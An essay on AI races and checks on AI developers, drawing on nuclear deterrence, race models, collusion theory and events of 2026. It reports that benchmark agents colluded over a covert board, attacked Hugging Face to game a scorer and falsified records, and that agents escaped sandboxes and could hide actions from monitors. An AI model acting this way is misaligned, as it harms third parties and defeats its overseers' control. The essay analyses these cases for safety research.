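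In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. The absence of nuclear war so far is also weaker evidence for Waltz than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At the same rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 63%.

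The economist Kaushik Basu drew a more hopeful lesson in a September 2026 column in Mint. He noted that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others acquired them. He would like the US and China to agree on limits for AI, but he thinks the US has no reason to develop it at full speed even without an agreement.

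Basu's history is oversimplified, because American restraint began while the US still had a nuclear monopoly. In 1945 the US was also trying to end a world war, so the monopoly may not explain why it used the bombs then. The comparison with AI also doesn't account for loss of control. A second nuclear power can deter the first from using its weapons, but a second country with superintelligent AI could not deter the first from losing control of its AI, and might lose control of its own.

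### Between anarchy and empire

The political scientist Daniel Deudney believes that people can escape anarchy without submitting to a single ruler. In *Bounding Power*, he argues that advances in technology have enlarged the area within which people need a common government to be safe, and that this area now covers the world. He wants this government to consist of institutions that restrain one another, an order he calls "negarchy", as distinct from anarchy and hierarchy.

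Takashi Inoguchi's 2008 review of *Bounding Power* describes the theory that people are secure when something restrains violence. Geography or a lack of advanced weapons sometimes provides that restraint, but otherwise people have to build it themselves. For example, a country that once relied on mountains to stop cavalry may now need a treaty or a union, because mountains don't stop missiles.

Deudney's historical example is the American Union between 1787 and 1861, which he describes in *The Philadelphian system*. He considers it neither a single state nor a set of separate ones, and thinks it addressed the dangers of both war among its members and despotism at home. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army was small. The example is encouraging because former colonies built the Union by agreement. But the Union also protected slavery and ended in a civil war that killed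 more than 600,000 people.

For the nuclear age, Deudney proposes arms-control institutions and laws that bind all states, without a world state that holds all the weapons, since such a state could kill its own citizens with impunity. He argues that people could build a world government without the armed power that governments have used against their own populations, because a world government would have no foreign enemies.

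Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, doubits that states would accept this. He thinks illiberal nuclear powers would see Deudney's institutions as disguised American rule, and he cites a 1946 American proposal to gradually give a United Nations agency control of atomic materials and know-how. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the US still had its bombs, which Craig says Stalin would never have accepted. The American government also thought the plan too risky, especially after it discovered Soviet spying, and offered a stricter version, the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union did not support. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held that even a 99% guarantee against cheating was not enough.

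Craig concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on weapons could end the danger of nuclear war for good, but he thinks states would refuse to join one that a single country dominated. Inoguchi has a similar worry about Deudney's plan, because Deudney's book does not make clear how the world could reach such a government without the violence and hierarchy it is meant to prevent.

### Why a race makes everyone less careful

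*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can lead developers to neglect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

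A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.536. It therefore gains by being less careful, and its rival has the same reason to lower its own safety.

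The cuts stop when both teams' safety has fallen to 0.5. A team that cut further to 0.4 would get 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238, which is less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team gets half what it would have got if both had stayed safe.

In general, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Five teams in the same position would lower their safety to 0.2, making the risk 80%. A team with four rivals will probably lose, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, but the same cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

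Information changes the risk too. These are the results of the model's formulas for *µ* = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Teams are most careful when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team is careless if the runner-up is close behind. Reducing enmity between teams always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

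More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because weak teams then gamble but seldom win. With *µ* = 10 and enmity of 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

These results are a problem for people who want rival AI developers to check one another, but the model leaves out most of the ways they could do so, such as inspecting, suing or stopping one another. In the model, the race also counts as a success whenever the AI works, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else. A single team would have no reason to neglect safety, so it looks ideal by this measure, although it might carry the greatest risk of tyranny.

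The paper's warning about information also applies less to inspections than it seems to. In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how hard they must race. An inspector could instead report whether a rival is keeping its safety promises, which would make an agreement to stay careful easier to trust.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at AI dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence between superpowers. Rivals have a reason to stop such a project because a country that builds superintelligent AI endangers them if it loses control of the AI and may dominate them if it keeps control.

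A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre. The paper argues that such attacks are hard to prevent. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

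States can police each other in this way without a treaty, but Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to keep the arrangement stable. They recommend that governments tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project, and agree not to fortify data centres. The superpowers did something similar in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

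The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and governments could not verify that others had stopped. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which China could see from space and would have reason to attack.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a standoff may be the default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. These cases show that states will attack dangerous projects, but such attacks can fail, since North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

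*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than a race because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make hidden sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, leaving states with only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence therefore conflicts with other safety measures, because the security that keeps terrorists from stealing an AI model would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

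In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz takes the proposal seriously but points out that it depends on several assumptions, including that governments could recognise a dangerous project in time. They would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a training run was about to produce something intolerable, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable.

Governments are also likely to mistake accidents for foreign attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which would help to hide sabotage. But that also means a government could retaliate against a rival over an ordinary software bug. AI agents that escape from their developers could cause the same confusion if they broke into a foreign data centre, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

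The arrangement also lets the most frightened or ambitious government veto projects that everyone else considers safe. It would not protect people from their own rulers, because a dictator whose AI could crush dissent at home but didn't threaten other countries might never provoke an attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligent AI would be self-defeating in three ways. It draws this conclusion from two assumptions made by supporters of racing, which it accepts for the sake of argument: that the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive.

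A race to build AI could start a war. If one country's AI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have a reason to attack before that AI was finished. Secrecy would not solve this, because the rival would have more reason to attack if its spies couldn't steal the research. If they could, the leading country would lose its advantage.

The winner could also lose control of its AI. The military advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too quickly for other countries to catch up or intervene. Such rapid improvement would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

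Even a country that won the race and controlled its AI might lose its freedom, because the few people in charge of the AI could use it to stage a coup. The project would have to be fast and secret, so the public and its representatives would have little chance to put limits on those people beforehand.

Katzke and Futerman argue that governments therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it believed the others would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each is better off racing whatever the others do. They illustrate the trust dilemma with two countries that each get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

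A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The paper therefore argues that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. It also predicts that large data centres will be hard to hide, at least until better algorithms or training spread over many sites make them unnecessary.

The Joint Chiefs' attitude in 1946 suggests that real governments want much more certainty. For these payoffs to require 99% confidence, being the only one to hold back would have to score about −790 instead of 0. A government that expected its rival to use the AI to conquer it might well score it that low. In the paper's example, a government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the AI, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

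The argument also depends on governments caring mainly about survival, since trust can restrain those that race out of fear. Suppose a ruler wants to dominate the world and values winning alone at 12, more than mutual restraint. He would race whether or not he trusted his rival, so verification would not persuade him to hold back. Inspectors might still warn other countries in time to stop him, if those countries had the means.

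### Rivals in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows both the pressure to race and a way to reduce it. In February the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model behaves similarly when every team's capability is public, because it can be only as careful as its lead allows.

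In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside them, coordinating the pace of development and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, also expressed support. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

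OpenAI's promise is evidence that rivals will sometimes copy one another's restraint. But evaluators burden a company much less than months of lost progress would, so the promise does not show that companies would match a more demanding commitment. Some companies paused after their own accidents, but this doesn't show it either, since they were not responding to a rival's restraint. Evaluators may do more good later, if each company can use their reports to check that its competitors are slowing down.

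Governments have been more cautious. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue about advanced AI. Within days Trump vowed never to "stifle" the technology. The channel could help stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI's attack for an act of war. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for a similar purpose, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. But neither government could use a hotline to check what the other is building, so each would still need inspectors or spies to know whether its rival was holding back.

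## Whether AI systems would check each other or join forces

Governments that inspect one another's AI projects will probably need AI to do it, because people can't read millions of pages of records or easily judge work that is beyond them. The inspection would be worthless if the inspecting AI sided with the AI it was inspecting.

Cotra describes a military version of this danger. The US and China may each come to depend on AI to defend against the other's AI. Developers are likely to train both systems in broadly similar ways. If both turned out badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the two systems had different goals.

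### Using AI to supervise AI

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks cooperation between AI systems is a real danger but has some hope of avoiding it. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he suggests that people could use AI systems to criticise, supervise and even rewrite one another. The right arrangement might protect people even if no single system was safe.

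He borrows an analogy from Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell the honest applicants from the dishonest ones. But if the applicants criticise one another, the child may only need to check a few simple facts.

Karnofsky's example is computer security. An AI that finds a software flaw might keep it secret and exploit it later. He would train other systems solely to find and fix flaws, so that reporting one earned more reward than almost anything else they could do. He would also use several of these systems and reward each for finding flaws the others had missed.

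Suppose ten of these inspectors find the same flaw, and each has an 80% chance of keeping it secret, independently of the rest. The chance that any given inspector's nine peers all stay quiet is then only 13%, so it does better to report the flaw unless the secret is worth more than about seven times the reward. But if the ten are copies that reason alike, an inspector that decides to stay quiet can expect the others to do the same, which makes secrecy much more attractive.

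Karnofsky also proposes having AI systems audit one another at random. The audited system might earn rewards for answers that people like, and the auditor for showing that a popular answer was misleading. Audits could train AI to deceive its auditors, but he thinks this may be harder to learn when the auditors are similar AIs than when they are human.

He names two ways this could fail. The auditors might pursue their own aims and serve them best by not warning people about the worst problems. Or the arguments between AI systems might become too difficult for people to judge, as when one adult tells the eight-year-old that another is lying and the other denies it. He would make the systems different enough that they would find it hard to coordinate. He also warns that AI systems might eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless, and that this is more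 likely to catch people unprepared if developers are racing.

### Making collusion difficult

Eric Drexler, who proposed Inheritance Day, is more confident. He argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can create conditions in which collusion is a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligent AI. He lists six conditions that help collusion and six that disrupt it.

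| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
|---|---|
| There are few actors | There are many |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| The actors are similar, with shared histories and aims | They are diverse, with different histories and opposed aims |
| Any two can communicate freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions and can observe one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and can observe little |
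| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Some of these conditions matter much more in combination. If a single critic can expose a false answer, a conspiracy among a thousand critics works only if all of them keep quiet. But if any hundred of them can carry out the plan alone, having a thousand critics just gives the conspiracy more potential recruits.

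Drexler would have several different AI systems propose plans and others criticise those plans. People would then choose a plan, advised by competing AI systems. Specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, while separate systems monitored the budget and reported to people. Many of the components would be fixed models that treated each problem as new and received only the information relevant to it. He thinks developers have ordinary reasons to work this way, since competing proposals and independent critics also produce better answers.

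Limiting communication between the systems would not be enough, because they can sometimes collude without it. The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer have studied language models that set high prices without being told to.

This could happen between two sellers, for example. Suppose each earns 10 a day while both keep their prices high. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 that day, but the rival retaliates and each then earns 4 a day. Over ten days, a seller that undercuts on the first day earns 54, while each earns 100 if both keep their prices high. The sellers only need to see each other's prices, and undercutting would earn more if they met for just one day. This is why Drexler's list includes limited observation and single decisions as well as limited communication.

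Drexler's argument applies best to a group of AI systems that one careful operator assembles, since that operator can control what they know. It applies less well when agents from rival companies deal with one another repeatedly on the open internet. He accepts that someone could deploy AI maliciously or carelessly, so he also wants strong defences against whatever they build.

### Checks that leave people out

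Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to overcome such obstacles by reading one another's code and making reliable deals. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* is much more optimistic about having many AI systems. A blogger who reviewed the book expects the truth to be somewhere between these two views, but can't tell which is closer to it.

The reviewer points out that the US Constitution works partly because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. AI systems may be much better at it. They might exchange complex ideas directly instead of putting them into words, and finish negotiations in seconds that would take people weeks. If so, they would probably cooperate more with one another than with people.

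The review compares people living among AI systems to cats living among people. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But people also agree among themselves that cats should be spayed, and cats can't take part in that discussion. Similarly, AI systems might restrain one another quite effectively while together governing people unchecked.

The reviewer doubts that AI systems would cooperate this closely when they first reach human level. An AI may be unable to tell whether another AI actually runs the code it shows. An AI's values may also be too messy to write into an agreement. These difficulties might give people some time, though the reviewer is unsure what they could do with it.

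The review takes Drexler's measures seriously but suggests that a typical software developer probably wouldn't bother with them unless worry about collusion became widespread. It estimates a 50% chance that the measures would give people enough time to use advice from superintelligent AI to create something more stable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a security test that became a large, unplanned experiment in AI collusion. The company set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that each require breaking into a program using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

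METR sent a small team, including a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

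Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the programs. The agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and within hours they could produce the right answer for any task. But they believed the scorer would also examine how they had got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

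The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up the second check that they tried to defeat in their largest joint projects, so they could have passed by submitting their answers.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part in the attack. The investigators found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but the others did not need its consent, so to act as a check it would have had to stop them or alert someone who could.

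The agents met most of Drexler's conditions for collusion. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Once they found the board, they could communicate freely, and they worked together for days. Partial collusion was also enough, since any agent's discovery could help the rest. Their large numbers provided more workers rather than disrupting the collusion, and one agent became a coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments.

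The incident counts against Drexler's hope that developers will, for ordinary practical reasons, create better conditions for AI systems to check one another. A leading company ran many copies of the same model on similar tasks for days. It tried to keep them from communicating, but that safeguard failed. The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because he never claimed that copies of one model would police one another under these conditions.

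Some agents also behaved less selfishly than Drexler's argument assumes. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could learn from the results. Many of the volunteers had little to lose because they believed they were already disqualified, and recruiters on the board used this to pressure them. Other agents were more cautious, including one that cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting its work because it decided the small benefit was not worth the risk. Even so, conditions that make collusion unprofitable for each agent may not prevent it if agents will accept a loss to help their copies.

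The agents developed checks on one another. They assigned owners to shared resources and let others put work on hold or veto it. When one owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for any veto and then took over. When the owner returned, it thanked its replacement. The checks did not always work well, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for anyone to veto a risky proposal. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

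These rules protected the agents' joint project from mistakes and impostors but did nothing to protect Hugging Face, just as a gang's rules for splitting the proceeds do nothing for its victims. This is a small example of what worried the blogger who compared people to cats.

### What the incident leaves open about rivals

The incident provides little evidence about whether one company's AI would expose another's. The other 5% of the attackers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model also from OpenAI. Sol accounted for about 10% of the main set of transcripts from agents that used the board, so it may have been less prone to attack. But the two models' runs may also have started and ended at different times, which could explain the difference.

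No agent was assigned to watch the others or stood to gain by reporting them. They were all trying to pass the same kind of test, so a general way of cheating would have helped them all. In Karnofsky's proposal, by contrast, an auditor is rewarded for finding fault. The agents' failure to restrain one another is therefore weak evidence about how such an auditor would behave.

Training may also explain some of the cooperation. A researcher told the investigators that these agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how much this training contributed, because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. If it was a major cause, developers might be able to train agents to cooperate only with authorised partners. But any company that trains its agents to work in teams could create the same problem by accident.

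Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards during tests, but this does not show that agents from different companies would help one another. A more useful experiment would put one company's model among another company's agents, reward it for reporting misconduct, and test whether it still reports misconduct after the other agents ask it for help.

The incident was not a conspiracy against humanity either. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When they tried to falsify records, they were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. The agents were pursuing a test score, but that did not make the people at Hugging Face any safer.

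### When the investigators used AI

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to analyze, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had made up about 5% of the attackers. This tried out in practice Karnofsky's idea of using AI to supervise AI that people could not supervise alone.

The AI analysts made the investigation possible, but their results were unreliable. They produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to trust much of the work without checking it.

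The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review it, that analyst suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, noting that the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

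The investigators found no evidence that either analyst was lying, though they could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis as a whole. Honest analysts could have made the same mistake. It looks like a correlated failure, since both analysts ran the same model and both were too lenient. A model from another company might have caught the problem, unless its training had given it the same bias.

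Auditors also need records that the systems they audit cannot alter. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false results that agents had inserted while testing ways to disguise their actions. The examples the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

### A constitution for AI agents

AgentCity, a design published in April 2026, is meant for AI agents that belong to different people and do business together with no central authority. It would keep tamper-evident records of the agents' work on a public blockchain. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), an earlier paper by the same lead author, borrows the separation of powers from Montesquieu, Locke and the American framers.

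| Branch | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | AI agents | Debate and vote on how to divide up a job |
| Execution | Software | Enforces the agreed rules while agents do the work |
| Adjudication | People | Freeze agents, settle disputes and punish agents' owners |

An agent's proposal needs at least five sponsors, and a vote counts only if 60% of the agents take part. An automatic check rejects any proposal that breaks the constitution. The rest become smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain whose terms are enforced automatically. People write the constitution and the rules of procedure, and the agents cannot change either.

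Agents then bid for the work. Before the software accepts an agent's results, the agent must submit a cryptographic fingerprint of its records, so that anyone can tell if it alters them later. Unusual behaviour triggers a freeze until people can review it. The review panel has at least five human adjudicators, and none may judge a case that involves their own agents. If they find misconduct, the agent's owner can lose a deposit.

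Madison relied on ambitious officials to defend their branches, but software has no ambition. AgentCity relies instead on software that blocks any agent action its rules do not permit, and on the self-interest of human owners, who lose money when their agents misbehave. This gives most owners a reason to supervise their agents, but a rich owner who didn't mind losing the deposit could let an agent keep misbehaving until the panel intervened.

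When the design appeared, its full experiments were still in progress, and the developers had run only small pilots with five agents and mock contracts. The main experiment will compare four versions, from one with no rules to the complete system, and run each ten times with 200 simulated agents. The developers make 60% of the agents cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% hostile.

Halfway through each run, the researchers will add 15 more hostile agents, five of which vote as a bloc. They will also remove 20 agents with good reputations and declare one completed project a failure. They predict that the full system will identify the bloc within two rounds of legislation at least 80% of the time, and will count the method as a failure if it does so less than half the time.

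The system detects collusion by looking for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. In the experiment, the five colluding agents submit identical rankings. The developers admit that this is the easiest kind of bloc to detect, and that a smaller group, or one that cooperates only on the most important votes, might never be caught.

Collusion would also be hard to detect in a population like the one that attacked Hugging Face, because copies of one model may rank proposals alike without any agreement between them. A sensitive detector could then flag most of the honest agents, while a less sensitive one could miss a real conspiracy. The agents might also make their plans outside AgentCity, which assumes that every economically important action passes through its contracts. Agents that share stolen passwords on an unofficial message board would leave no trace in those contracts.

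The main experiment also leaves out some of the hardest cases. A program with fixed decision rules stands in for the human panel, so the results won't show whether real people would be competent, honest or quick enough. The experiment also excludes owners who deliberately misuse their agents and a corrupt AI company whose model runs many of the agents. The developers recommend using models from several companies to reduce the danger from a corrupt one.

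AgentCity's developers concede that the system has no defence if most of the agents are hostile and someone has also corrupted the human panel. As agents become more capable, even an honest panel may need AI to help it understand the evidence. If those AI advisers ran the same model as the agents on trial, they might excuse the same misconduct, as the investigators' AI analysts did.

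## Which checks on AI developers can stop them

AgentCity is still an experiment, but the companies that build the most powerful AI already face checks from directors, evaluators, regulators, courts and their own staff. The table applies Madison's tests of will, means and motive to the main checks on AI developers as of December 2026.

| Check | Independent of the developer? | Able to stop it? | Motive to stop it? |
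|---|---|---|---|
| Board and safety team | Partly | Yes | Mixed, since they share in its success |
| Outside evaluators | Partly, since it grants them access | No, but they can expose faults | Their reputation, though they also want to be invited back |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | Public safety |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Partly, since it hires them | No | Weak |
| US president and officials | Yes | Yes | Depends on the president |
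| European Commission | Yes | Within the EU | Mixed, since Europe also wants investment |
| California and New York | Yes | Only through the courts | Strong in California |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, but not of the president | Only through the courts | Depends on the president |
| Employees | No | Yes, if enough refuse | Conscience, against pay and shares |

### Pauses that developers chose

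A board can stop almost anything its company does. It can dismiss the chief executive, and at OpenAI a committee of directors can halt the release of a model. But directors are also responsible for the company's success, and safety staff work for the executives whose plans they may have to oppose. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 but had to reinstate him after employees threatened to leave.

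In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was running it. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

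In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses, and that none gave agents an easy way onto the internet without its monitors noticing.

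Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that a leading company can halt valuable work at short notice. They are weaker evidence that anyone else can force it to, because the company that caused the problem decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. Outsiders had some influence, since Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. A harder test would be whether a company would pause before anything had gone wrong in public, even if it would lose its lead.

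### What evaluators can see and say

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. METR and Redwood Research had already tried something similar at OpenAI, each sending one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises.

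Two people needed only three weeks to find a serious flaw in the system OpenAI relied on to catch misbehaving agents. Agents could use the flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The pair also found that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, might be able to bypass its security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators, METR and Redwood, agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published.

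Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its own results. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. METR fits this description better than Accenture, another evaluator. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic built around Claude, so it has more to lose from a damning report.

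On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers study models during training.

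Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors announced most of these restrictions themselves. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. It notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments to the White House and did not mention the pledge.

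Companies have a legitimate reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator could carry their secrets to a rival. But a company with something to hide would want the same limits. Letting a company choose its own evaluator also creates a conflict of interest, which is an old problem in auditing. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry.

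AISI, which measured how well open models can hack, has no such conflict because the British government funds it. But it relies on developers for access to unreleased models and cannot block their release. Evaluators of either kind can warn the public about a danger, but someone with more power must act on the warning.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promised what Trump called "self-policing": controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and oversight by a committee of its board.

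There is little to judge the accord by yet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates that officials and companies set on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January as well.

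The accord has probably encouraged some outside scrutiny, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November agreements. But an auditor who finds a dangerous fault can only report it, and the company may carry on. The White House could threaten to impose binding rules if companies ignore their auditors, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. That threat is not very convincing now, since *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

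### Governments that can compel a developer

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can stop a developer quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI #175* reports that in the summer of 2026, officials used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable, and Anthropic had to take the model down at 90 minutes' notice. It returned a few weeks later, when OpenAI was still waiting for the government's decision on GPT-5.6.

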